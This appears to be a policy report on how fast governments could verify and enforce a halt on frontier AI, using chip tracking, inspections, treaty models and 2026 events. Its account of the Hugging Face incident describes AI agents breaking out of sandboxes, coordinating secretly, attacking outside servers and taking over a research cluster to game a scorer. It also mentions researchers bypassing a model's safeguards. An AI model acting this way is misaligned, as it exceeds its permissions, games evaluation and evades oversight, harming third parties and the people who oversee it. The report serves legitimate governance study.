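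Governments have sometimes been much faster. In July 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union took ten days to settle a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They had been discussing a test ban since 1958, and they finished quickly partly because they left out underground tests, for which they couldn't agree on inspections. Each side could detect the tests that the treaty did ban from outside its rival's territory. Limiting a treaty to what can be detected from outside is less useful for AI. Satellites can spot a large data centre, but Harack and colleagues point out that one state can't reliably learn what another's chips are computing without the other state's cooperation.

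Better technology might also speed up the talks. Harack and colleagues say that new ways of verifying missiles helped make the 1987 treaty possible. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* cites a forecast of a 19 percent chance of an American–Chinese AI treaty by 2030, and its author would raise that to about 30 percent if tamper-evident devices were available by 2029. These numbers are guesses, but they suggest that a government that delayed research until it had a treaty might have more trouble getting one.

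### Inspectors instead of devices

Some people think the technology for monitoring a slowdown is already good enough, and that only politicians' reluctance is preventing one. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that inspectors work alongside the staff of AI companies and data centres, question them and examine the hardware. It compares hiding a training run from these inspectors to taking off from an airport without the control tower noticing.

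Scher and Thiergart partly agree. They write that inspectors could immediately begin counting chips and installing cameras in data centres, and that such access can often replace technology that hasn't been developed yet. They conclude that governments could probably verify many AI agreements even if they had to do it very soon.

This seems to conflict with Harack and colleagues' finding that governments can't yet verify rules on data-centre computing, mainly because the two assume governments would give up different amounts of secrecy. An American inspector who could read all the code in a Chinese data centre could recognise a forbidden training run without a FlexHEG. But she might also see military work or a company's most valuable algorithms, and China would expect its own inspectors to have the same access in Texas. Much of the lead time is for building devices that can confirm what a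 chip is doing without revealing anything else. A government frightened enough to accept the loss of secrecy could skip much of that work.

A developer could divide a large training run between, say, 20 sites with 5,000 chips each, so inspectors would have to cover fairly small data centres. Scher and Thiergart think a government willing to cheat could easily afford to split a run this way, even if it cost 30 percent more than using one site. Registering other data centres that owners could convert to AI might add thousands or tens of thousands of sites. Inspectors would still miss any site they didn't know about, and no international body employs AI inspectors today.

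So AI Frontiers is probably right about a slowdown at a few large, declared companies and data centres. Its case is weaker for a long halt that has to prevent secret projects.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the American government showed how quickly it could act against a single AI company. On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organisations for defending computer systems.

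Amazon researchers then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. An administration official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the government had unsuccessfully asked Anthropic to pause the release. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to keep all foreign nationals from using either model.

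Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered people abroad and foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours.

The government allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, ending an order that had lasted 18 days. Anthropic restored access the next day, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

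#### The legal power

The Commerce Department could act this quickly because it used an existing power. Under American export rules, it can send a company an "is informed" letter requiring it to get a licence before exporting a particular product. The letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new rule would normally require. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) notes that the government had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China but had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

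It is doubtful that the power extends that far. The rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country, but someone who uses Fable over the internet receives only its answers, not a copy of the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the department said in 2016 that potential access to technology does not count as releasing it. The letter also relied on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China, though the order applied to foreigners from every country. In January the House of Representatives had passed a separate bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it.

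A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later. An order on weak legal ground can therefore work for a few weeks if the company it targets obeys, but a halt lasting months or years would have to survive lawsuits.

The government also acted before the two sides agreed on the facts. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the bypass could make Fable work as a cyberweapon. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) replied that the flaw was narrow and that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding but complied that evening.

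#### What continued

The order stopped people from using two models. Anthropic's other models and its competitors' models stayed available. As Anthropic described it, the order did not require the company to stop training new models.

Because of the order, Anthropic worked with the government to train an improved classifier, a smaller AI system that screens for dangerous requests. Anthropic reported that the classifier blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time.

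The restriction on foreign employees came closest to affecting research. Rozenshtein warned that such a control could keep some of the people best able to fix a model from working on it. Anthropic did not mention a delay to its research in either of its statements, and its American staff could still work.

The government treated OpenAI similarly. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that it had asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, and Nolan writes that OpenAI had to delay the full release. But OpenAI kept testing models internally, and those tests led to the July break-in at Hugging Face, so restrictions on releases could not have prevented it.

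### From stopping a release to stopping development

Some people took the suspension as evidence that a frightened government could order the big American companies to stop development and settle the details later. Others replied that the government had stopped only a release, and that a company can keep developing a model it isn't allowed to sell. They added that outside researchers then can't test the model, while the company continues to use it.

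The reply is right about what happened in June, but it doesn't show that an order to stop development would be slow. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so they can interrupt a run within hours and resume it later. The order itself could take effect almost as quickly as the one in June because there are so few companies to notify.

It would be harder to find the legal authority, because export controls don't stop Americans from training models at home. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that in July Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would give the government a shutdown power. Congress might take a long time to pass any such law. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, had not become law by early December 2026. Congress can move faster after a shocking event. The Patriot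 Act became law 45 days after the September 11 attacks, but AI companies could do a lot of training in that time.

An order to stop training would also be harder to check. Hundreds of millions of people could see that Fable no longer worked when Anthropic switched it off, but outsiders can't see whether a company has stopped a training run. Officials would need to read the records of what the company's chips were doing or station people in the building. If other companies followed Anthropic in admitting outside evaluators, those evaluators could do some of this on the first day. Employees might also report violations, especially if their managers risked prison.

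An emergency order would have to settle some details from the start. A ban on all training would have prevented Anthropic from making the classifier that fixed Fable's safeguards. If the order exempted safety work, someone would have to decide what counted, and companies would have a reason to describe their ordinary research as safety work. Officials would also have to say whether companies could use their existing models for AI research, since those models help develop the next ones. Officials could write an order with rough answers in a few days, but they would do it better with a draft prepared beforehand.

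The length of a domestic halt would depend mainly on what other countries did. *America First*, an article prompted by the Pacing the Frontier statement, argues that only the United States can currently produce a frontier model, so it might be able to slow down without waiting for China. This is a good argument for a short halt, perhaps of about six months, which is how far MIRI estimates the nearest Chinese company is behind. If the United States began its preparations on the day it stopped, inspections could start within those six months and a chip register might be nearly ready by the end, but none of the new devices would be ready.

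| | Crude domestic halt | Verified international halt |
|---|---|---|
| Who stops | American companies | Companies in every participating country, including China |
| What it needs first | Legal authority and an order | An agreement, a chip register and ways to check data centres |
| Lead time | Days if the law exists; weeks to years if Congress must pass one | About 3 to 8 years with devices added to existing chips; less if governments accept intrusive inspections |
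| Time from order to stop | Hours or days | Probably days at known sites; nobody has tried |
| How rivals can check | Mostly through their intelligence agencies | Inspectors and devices |
| How long it could last | Until a rival catches up, perhaps 6 months | As long as the members comply |

Activation time is the time between the order and the stop, and it begins only when a government has both a warning and the means to act on it. The June suspension is good evidence that activation time can be short. It is much weaker evidence about lead time, because Congress had passed the export-control law in 2018 and Anthropic already had complete control over who could use its models.

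The United States and China could also agree on a crude halt without waiting for new devices. Each would switch off its largest training clusters and let the other's inspectors confirm that they stayed off. The inspectors would learn few secrets from an idle data centre and wouldn't need to read any code. Most of the lead time would then go to negotiation, which two frightened governments might finish in weeks. But customers would lose any services that ran on the same chips, and inspectors would still have no good way to find hidden clusters.

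## Does stopping get harder while the means are being built?

Fitting monitoring devices to the world's AI chips could take three to eight years. In that time companies will buy many more chips, and researchers will find ways to train AI with fewer of them. Governments would then have to account for more chips, and anyone trying to evade a halt would need to hide fewer of them.

### More chips

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that by the end of 2025 chipmakers had sold AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million H100s, triple the total a year earlier. A November 2026 item in its *Our latest work* puts the past year's growth at 2.6 times. At that rate the world would have the equivalent of about 50 million H100s by the end of 2026 and 350 million by the end of 2028.

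Chips are also getting more powerful. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts one Google TPUv7 chip as 2.3 H100s, so a cluster with a given amount of computing power needs fewer chips and a smaller building than it used to.

A halt depends mostly on the chips that inspectors can't find. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post on Astral Codex Ten, reports an estimate that the United States and China could together locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. The missing 1.5 percent would have been 300,000 H100s at the end of 2025. If the share stayed the same, the number would be nearly 800,000 at the end of 2026 and more than 5 million at the end of 2028. The share might well fall, since most new chips go into huge data centres. But as Barnett points out, a secret project needs a certain number of chips, whatever fraction of the world's supply that is.

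Barnett also warns that governments expecting a halt might stockpile chips beforehand. Serious talk of a treaty could therefore add to the hidden supply.

### Better algorithms

Researchers can measure progress in algorithms by finding a new model that matches an older one's test scores and comparing the compute used to train each. For example, if one model took 10²⁵ FLOP to train and an equally capable one took 2 × 10²⁴ a year later, the compute required fell fivefold in a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) includes a check of this kind.

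Barnett cites estimates of algorithmic progress from 3 to 60 times a year, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) reports a recent estimate of about 6. After including better chips and higher spending, it conservatively estimates that "effective compute" grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, someone who kept the same share of the world's computing power hidden could do about a hundred times as much useful training after two years.

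Small hidden clusters may benefit less than these averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 percent of the gains it measured, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes. Developers switched to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and found a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes help large training runs more than small ones. If much of the progress in algorithms comes from training bigger models, a halt would also slow that progress, but governments would get this benefit only after the halt began.

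Progress in algorithms is very hard to undo. Governments can buy back or dismantle chips, but they can't make researchers forget a published method. Barnett rates the spread of chips as difficult to reverse and progress in algorithms as almost impossible.

Researchers are also getting better at training one model across many distant sites. If each site were small enough to avoid registration, a developer could carry out a large training run without registering any of them. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unregistered clusters, lowering the size at which owners must register them, or asking internet providers to look for the traffic that such training produces. Capable cheats might disguise the traffic, and a lower size limit would require many more owners to register.

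### The same threshold two years later

*How to Catch a GPU* lists four proposed agreements with numerical limits on training. The thresholds at which their bans start range from 10²⁴ FLOP, in MIRI's draft treaty, to 10²⁷ FLOP. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Suppose that in late 2026 governments ban training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP. Suppose also that, with today's algorithms, three dangerous systems would take 3 × 10²⁷, 3 × 10²⁸ and 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP to train, so the ban covers all three. The table shows how much compute each would take in late 2028 at three rates of algorithmic progress.

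| Needed in late 2026 | Late 2028, at 3× a year | Late 2028, at 6× a year | Late 2028, at 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10²⁷ | 3.3 × 10²⁶ | 8.3 × 10²⁵ | 8.3 × 10²³ |
| 3 × 10²⁸ | 3.3 × 10²⁷ | 8.3 × 10²⁶ | 8.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 × 10²⁹ | 3.3 × 10²⁸ | 8.3 × 10²⁷ | 8.3 × 10²⁵ |
| **Systems the ban still covers: 3** | **2** | **1** | **0** |

The number of chips needed falls just as fast. In late 2026, the first system would take about 350,000 H100s running for 100 days at half their top speed. Two years later, with a sixfold drop each year, the same system would take about 10,000.

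Governments could lower the limit as algorithms improved. If algorithms improved sixfold each year, governments would have to cut the limit from 10²⁷ to about 8 × 10²⁵ within two years to keep covering all three systems, and many more companies would then need permission for their work. Governments could also start with a much lower limit, such as MIRI's, which would still cover all three systems after two years of sixfold annual improvement, and two of them if the annual improvement were 60-fold. A lower limit would work for longer, but it would stop more harmless work from the first day.

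### Breakout time

Breakout time is how long a party that breaks a halt would need to reach dangerous capabilities. The term comes from nuclear diplomacy, where it usually means the time a country needs to produce enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was meant to lengthen the country's breakout time, which is how long it would need to produce enough enriched uranium for a bomb. American officials estimated this at two or three months, and the negotiators wanted to extend it to at least a year so that inspectors could notice a violation and other governments could respond. Iran took about two-thirds of its centrifuges out of service and got rid of 98 percent of its enriched uranium. The United States left the deal in 2018, a little over two years after it took effect, and Iran later expanded its enrichment. In July 2024 Antony Blinken, the American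 secretary of state, put Iran's breakout time at one or two weeks.

An AI treaty would have to meet a similar condition:

breakout time > time to detect a violation + time to respond.

If inspectors needed eight months to discover a secret project and governments needed two more to stop it, breakout time would have to be more than ten months.

The Iran deal lengthened breakout time by taking away machines and material. An AI halt that let companies keep buying chips would shorten breakout time. A halt that began later, when AI was more advanced, would probably also leave less time between a violation and a dangerous system, because better AI systems help researchers build the next ones.

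### How the clock runs during a pause

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models these ideas mathematically, with two players, a leader and a follower, who could be the United States and China. In the main example, the follower starts six months behind. It advances partly through its own research and partly by picking up the leader's discoveries, which at first account for 81 percent of its progress.

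If only the leader stopped, the follower would take 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag, because it would have less and less left to copy. In a simplified version of the model, the catch-up time is

T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a),

where G is the gap in capability, δ is the share of the gap that the follower closes each month by copying, and a is the speed of its own research. A bigger gap lengthens the catch-up, and faster research of its own shortens it.

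Now suppose both countries agree to pause. The gap stays the same, but both keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that a country needs four times the compute to do research twice as fast. After 24 months, the follower has 16 times as much compute and can do its own research four times as fast. If it starts a secret project then, it reaches the paused leader's level much sooner than it would have at the beginning. In the simplified formula, quadrupling *a* cuts a 12-month catch-up to about five months. The full model, in which research also speeds up during the catch-up, gives these figures:

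| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months |
| 6 | 10.25 months |
| 12 | 8.61 months |
| 18 | 7.10 months |
| 24 | 5.74 months |

An inspection system that was fast enough on the first day can therefore become too slow. If the follower cheated at month 12 and inspectors took ten months to detect it, the inspectors would meet a one-year detection standard, but the follower would already have overtaken the leader.

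#### Why the countries would stop cooperating

Gan then asks how long both countries would choose to stay in the agreement. In the example, each gets 2.5 points if both pause and 1 point if both race. If one cheats and the other doesn't respond in time, the cheater gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. If inspectors catch the cheating in time, the other country restarts and both race again.

Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught in time is at least 32 percent. When the follower needs 12 months to catch up, inspectors have 12 months to find the project. As the catch-up time shrinks, they must search harder to have the same chance of finding it. At the start, monitoring uses up about 0.9 of the 1.5 points each country gains by pausing instead of racing. Harder searching uses up more, and by month 18.9, when the catch-up time has fallen to 6.89 months, it uses up the whole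 gain. Inspectors could still do the work after that, but both countries would rather race than accept that much monitoring.

With a 32 percent chance of detection, a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three, which is little comfort to anyone who thinks one successful violation could cause a catastrophe. Cutting the chance of success to one in ten would take six times as much monitoring at the start, more than three times what either country in the example would pay for.

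#### What changes the date

Gan varies the assumptions one at a time:

| Change to the example | Last month of voluntary cooperation |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8, the end of the period the example covers |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cooperation never starts |
| The leader takes two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
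| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Copying provides 41 percent of the follower's early progress | 2.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and copies nothing | Cooperation never starts |
| The follower expects to do a little worse in a race (45 percent of control instead of 50) | 10.8 |
| The time to answer cheating by the leader also shrinks | 12.4 |

The exact date deserves little weight, because Gan had no evidence for the point values or the cost of monitoring and calls them illustrative. The direction is more reliable. In every variation where the countries have any time to respond, they have less after two years than at the start.

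The assumption that compute doubles every six months is also on the high side. That is fourfold growth a year, about as fast as OpenAI's compute grew in 2025. The world's total compute has lately grown by a factor of 2.6 a year, doubling about every nine months, and at that rate cooperation in the example would probably last more than two years. But the follower could start closer behind. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that since January the best downloadable models have trailed the best closed ones by only four months.

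The danger of a race can also weaken an agreement. The point values imply a 40 percent chance of catastrophe if both countries race, but the model's simulation of a full-speed race gives 80 percent. At 80 percent, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, so its threat to restart would not deter the follower. The threat becomes believable again after 6.1 months of safety research, and cooperation then works only until month 10.4.

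#### The plan that Gan tests

The model is meant to test the five-year pause in *AI 2040*, a scenario that AI Futures Project published in July 2026 and that is also known as Plan A. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They let AI advance under joint supervision until 2035, pause when it reaches the level of the best human experts, and resume in 2040.

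Five years is far longer than 18.9 months, but Gan doesn't conclude that Plan A would fail. Cheaper monitoring, a faster response and shared safety research could all extend the agreement. But the example starts its pause when AI can automate machine-learning engineering. Plan A would pause later, by which point AI research in the model runs ten times as fast for the same compute, so a violation might succeed sooner.

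The AI Futures Project's own estimate is much more reassuring. *Introducing Plan A*, whose author helped write the scenario, estimates that a country that hid 1.5 percent of its own compute would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion and gain a decisive advantage. Much of the difference comes from where the estimates end. Gan counts only the time until the follower passes the paused leader, and acknowledges that the leader in the example would still reach top-expert AI first after its scheduled restart. If a brief lead is worth little, the follower has much less reason to cheat.

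In Gan's model, the follower's secret project gets stronger as its compute grows. Under Plan A, however, inspectors would follow every new chip to a monitored data centre, so a hidden project would be mostly limited to the chips it had at the start. Governments could also limit how many chips factories make, as MIRI's draft treaty allows. If either measure worked, hidden projects would gain strength much more slowly, though they would still benefit from better algorithms.

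### Does enforcement fail below some size?

*How to Catch a GPU* looks for what it calls the enforcement breaking point, the project size below which a measure stops working. Governments would have to keep monitored chips within the rules, bring new chips under monitoring, and find hidden chips.

The first two tasks are about equally hard whether the limit is high or low. Inspectors can switch off a monitored data centre, and they can follow new chips from the few factories that make them. Finding hidden chips gets much harder as the number needed for a violation falls, because a small data centre looks like many other buildings.

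| Size of hidden site | What an observer could see | What it could be mistaken for |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for such a small building | A cryptocurrency mine or an ordinary data centre |
| 1,000 H100s | Air-cooled chillers | A hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 H100s | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | Millions of commercial buildings |

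In one test, a program that searched satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts (roughly 10,000 H100s) but missed all four smaller ones. Small data centres are also harder to find in electricity records. The world has perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

So detection gets much worse somewhere below 10,000 H100s, about the number that the first system in the earlier example would need after two years of sixfold progress. This threshold is uncertain because it comes from a single study of public images, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. It also applies only if nobody is trying to hide their site. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that a determined government might conceal 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though the upper end would be difficult.

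Records of chip sales give a rough upper limit on how many chips could go untraced. Of 20.2 million H100-equivalents, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that investigators could trace most of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be.

If governments tracked every new chip, they would need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began. Each year without tracking adds to the chips they would have to find in that search.

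### What could make stopping easier

Verification technology will improve during the same years. *Introducing Plan A* expects equipment for monitoring declared data centres to be ready in one or two years, sooner than most estimates for building and installing such devices. The suggestions for further work that accompany *Plan A* report that people have already started on parts of a retrofit that would limit existing chips to running finished models. MIRI expects that basic tools for confirming which model a rival has submitted for testing will soon be available, but doubts that existing chips could withstand an attack by a well-funded government.

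These tools would make a halt cheaper and less intrusive at known sites. In Gan's example, halving the cost of monitoring adds more than a year of cooperation. But a device inside a declared data centre can't find an undeclared data centre, and finding undeclared sites is the task that gets harder fastest. Better satellite analysis or rewards for whistleblowers would help more with that task.

Growth in chips may also slow. Epoch AI estimates that spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year. The leading companies are increasing their compute faster than the industry as a whole, and within a few years there could be no capacity left for them to take over from other companies. For them to keep quadrupling their compute each year after that, total spending would have to more than double annually, which the economy could support only if AI made it grow much faster.

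Much of the new computing power is going to places that are easy to find. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. A halt that began with those five companies would therefore cover a larger share of the world's chips than it would have two years earlier. China's sites are smaller but still large enough to see. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world.

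The biggest training runs are growing as well: their compute has increased about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If that continues, the first AI system dangerous enough to justify a halt will probably come from one of the largest data centres, where governments could find it and turn it off. Developers who tried to match that system a few years later, with better algorithms and a few thousand chips, would be harder to stop.

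## Would a prepared government stop when warned, and would stopping once help?

A government that could halt AI might still decide not to. No government has faced that decision, because none yet has the means for a verified international halt. But in the second half of 2026, companies and governments had to respond to something that looked a lot like a warning shot.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

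The trouble began in May, while OpenAI was training several research models that it didn't plan to release. It was using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success. The agents worked in sandboxes, virtual computers that in most cases had no internet access and no way to contact other agents. But the sandboxes fetched software from a shared store. On 12 May, an agent left a note in the store asking the others for a missing file. Two weeks later, an agent got the store to contact the internet on its behalf.

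An internal team noticed some of this in late May, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the store. The managers who dealt with the crash didn't know how much the agents had been communicating. They rebuilt the store, which happened to erase the agents' messages, and resumed testing. By 8 July the agents had a new message board.

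The test was called ExploitGym. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and some of those were impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks wrote most of the posts on the message board and began looking for ways to cheat.

Three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), spent six days at OpenAI investigating for METR. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden codes, but they wrongly believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had found them. The investigators think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than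 to steal the answers as early reports suggested. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, while others refused.

The agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers by 11 July. OpenAI's security alarm went off eight days later, when the agents were also taking control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. The company connected the two events on 20 July and told the public the next day. It had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but hadn't run it on these tests. OpenAI says the current version of that software would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

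OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, agreed in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* and added that it "might be the last one we get".

The warning was much less clear at the time than it is in hindsight. Seven and a half weeks passed between the first unauthorised use of the internet and the alarm, and for most of that time people at OpenAI had already seen part of the evidence. Under a treaty that required a halt after such an incident, governments would have recognised it no sooner than OpenAI's own staff did, unless inspectors had been watching the tests.

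The outside investigation also had limits that matter to anyone hoping to base a halt on one. OpenAI chose which dates the investigators could examine and could remove private information from their report. The investigators had so much material that they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They say they stand by their conclusions, but they knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. Inspectors with a legal right of entry wouldn't have that concern.

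### What OpenAI stopped

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use internet-connected tools. It restored a restricted way of running code fairly quickly, then decided job by job what else could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August.

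OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to the break-in and to a separate model, Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI decided that Astra might have reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks in its safety policy. The company told the White House that it would delay Astra's release. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this may have been the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing work on one of its own models because of the model's cyberattack capabilities.

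OpenAI's policy called for a pause at that level, so a rule written in advance seems to have had some effect. But the company itself decided whether the rule applied, how much to stop and when to start again. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the pause a positive sign and said that pacing means companies giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) points out that nothing guarantees they will.

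In late September, OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it had fallen short in tests of alignment, or whether a model does what its developers and users intend, Reuters reported. That didn't stop OpenAI from developing a better successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November.

The August pause led to some lasting equipment and rules. OpenAI now monitors all training and testing in which its strongest models use tools. The monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. If the system raises its most serious kind of alert and staff can't show within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The company has also clarified who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it. These measures help OpenAI pause its own work, but no rival or government can use them to check whether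 it has stopped.

### What governments did

Two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act within days of OpenAI's disclosure. SAN's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* reported that the bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. That would add to the means of pausing AI, but Congress has not passed the bill.

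On 3 September, five state legislators from New York, Illinois and California, who had sponsored what they call the country's three strongest state laws on frontier AI safety, published a joint statement. In the statement, hosted by the New York State Assembly, they ask AI companies to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately and let third parties verify it. They say the framework would not replace government action, but they expect AI to advance faster than governments can act. This is an unusual concession for legislators, and it means they were asking the companies to build the capacity that governments lacked.

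Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington later that month. Their governments agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, say it ended without a formal AI agreement. Before the summit, officials had discussed giving each other early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

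The incident channel adds a little pause capacity. If an AI system escaped from an American company, the White House could tell Beijing what had happened before Chinese officials mistook it for an attack. A government that wanted a joint halt would also know whom to call. But neither side could use the channel to check how the other's chips were being used.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the channel to a nuclear hotline. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to their hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and to the partial test ban a month later. A frightening event can therefore lead first to a hotline and then to a treaty, but both countries kept building nuclear weapons for years afterwards.

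On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general). The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of controls that companies should have:

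1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, including whether they break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks them independently.
4. A committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulations, though Trump called it "morally binding". None of the four layers requires a company to stop training a model. In a future halt, the outside auditors could help confirm that training had stopped, because they would already be familiar with the companies. But they would need different instructions and would have to report to someone other than the company.

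| Response | Added pause capacity? | Stopped anything? |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown bill, July | Not unless Congress passes it | No |
| OpenAI's slowdown, July and August | Yes, within OpenAI | Some training for two weeks and the largest planned run for longer |
| State legislators' statement, 3 September | No, but it asked companies to create some | No |
| US–China incident channel, late September | A little | No |
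| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, late September | No | One release |
| White House Accord, 29 September | A little, if auditors get enough access | No |

The company responsible for the incident stopped some of its own work, but governments did not stop any AI work. This is discouraging for a plan that relies on governments to halt AI after a warning.

### How much one case can show

The American government was unprepared in July, with no clear legal power to stop a company from training a model and no way to verify that Chinese companies had stopped. Trump says he opposes a slowdown because China would gain an advantage. Good verification might have answered that objection, and if so, the government's inaction is weak evidence of what it would do once it had the means to stop. But if only a lack of verification had held the government back, it would have had a strong reason to start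 building verification in August, and it announced no such programme.

The warning was also fairly mild. The agents obtained some private data, but nobody was hurt and OpenAI's products kept working. People who expected governments to halt AI only after a disaster could say the summer's events don't test their view.

It is hard to tell which event caused which response. OpenAI slowed down because of both the break-in and Astra. The employees' call for tools to pace AI came a week after the break-in became public, and Amodei's call for a slowdown came in September. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had got into outside systems during tests. The state legislators and the White House were responding to all of this at once.

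*What Makes a Warning Shot?* argues that little about the Hugging Face hack was new, and that the interesting question is why it got so much attention when earlier events hadn't. If timing and publicity explain the attention better than the danger does, a more serious incident could get a weaker response. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a New York Times report that, months before the first break-in, senior managers at OpenAI had dismissed internal warnings about safety.

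The same administration had acted quite differently in June, when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models over a flaw in their safeguards. Largely the same officials were involved in that decision and in the response to the break-in. Officials may find it easier to act against a specific product from one company than to slow a whole industry.

### What the public wanted

The government's position differed sharply from public opinion. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64 percent of American adults said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent said the pace was about right and 8 percent said it was too slow. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that the concern crossed party lines and that 67 percent disapproved of how Trump was handling AI.

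The poll also asked what the government should prioritise. About eight in ten respondents said keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of protecting workers (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About half said so of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. Trump's main argument against a slowdown, competition with China, therefore rests on the goal that the fewest respondents considered important among these four.

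These figures don't show that most Americans want a halt. Someone can think AI is moving too fast and instead want better rules, slower growth or help for people who lose their jobs. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he feared self-driving trucks would replace him. A halt on frontier training might do little for him, because companies could keep improving and selling such specialised systems. MIRI's draft treaty, for example, allows exceptions for self-driving vehicles.

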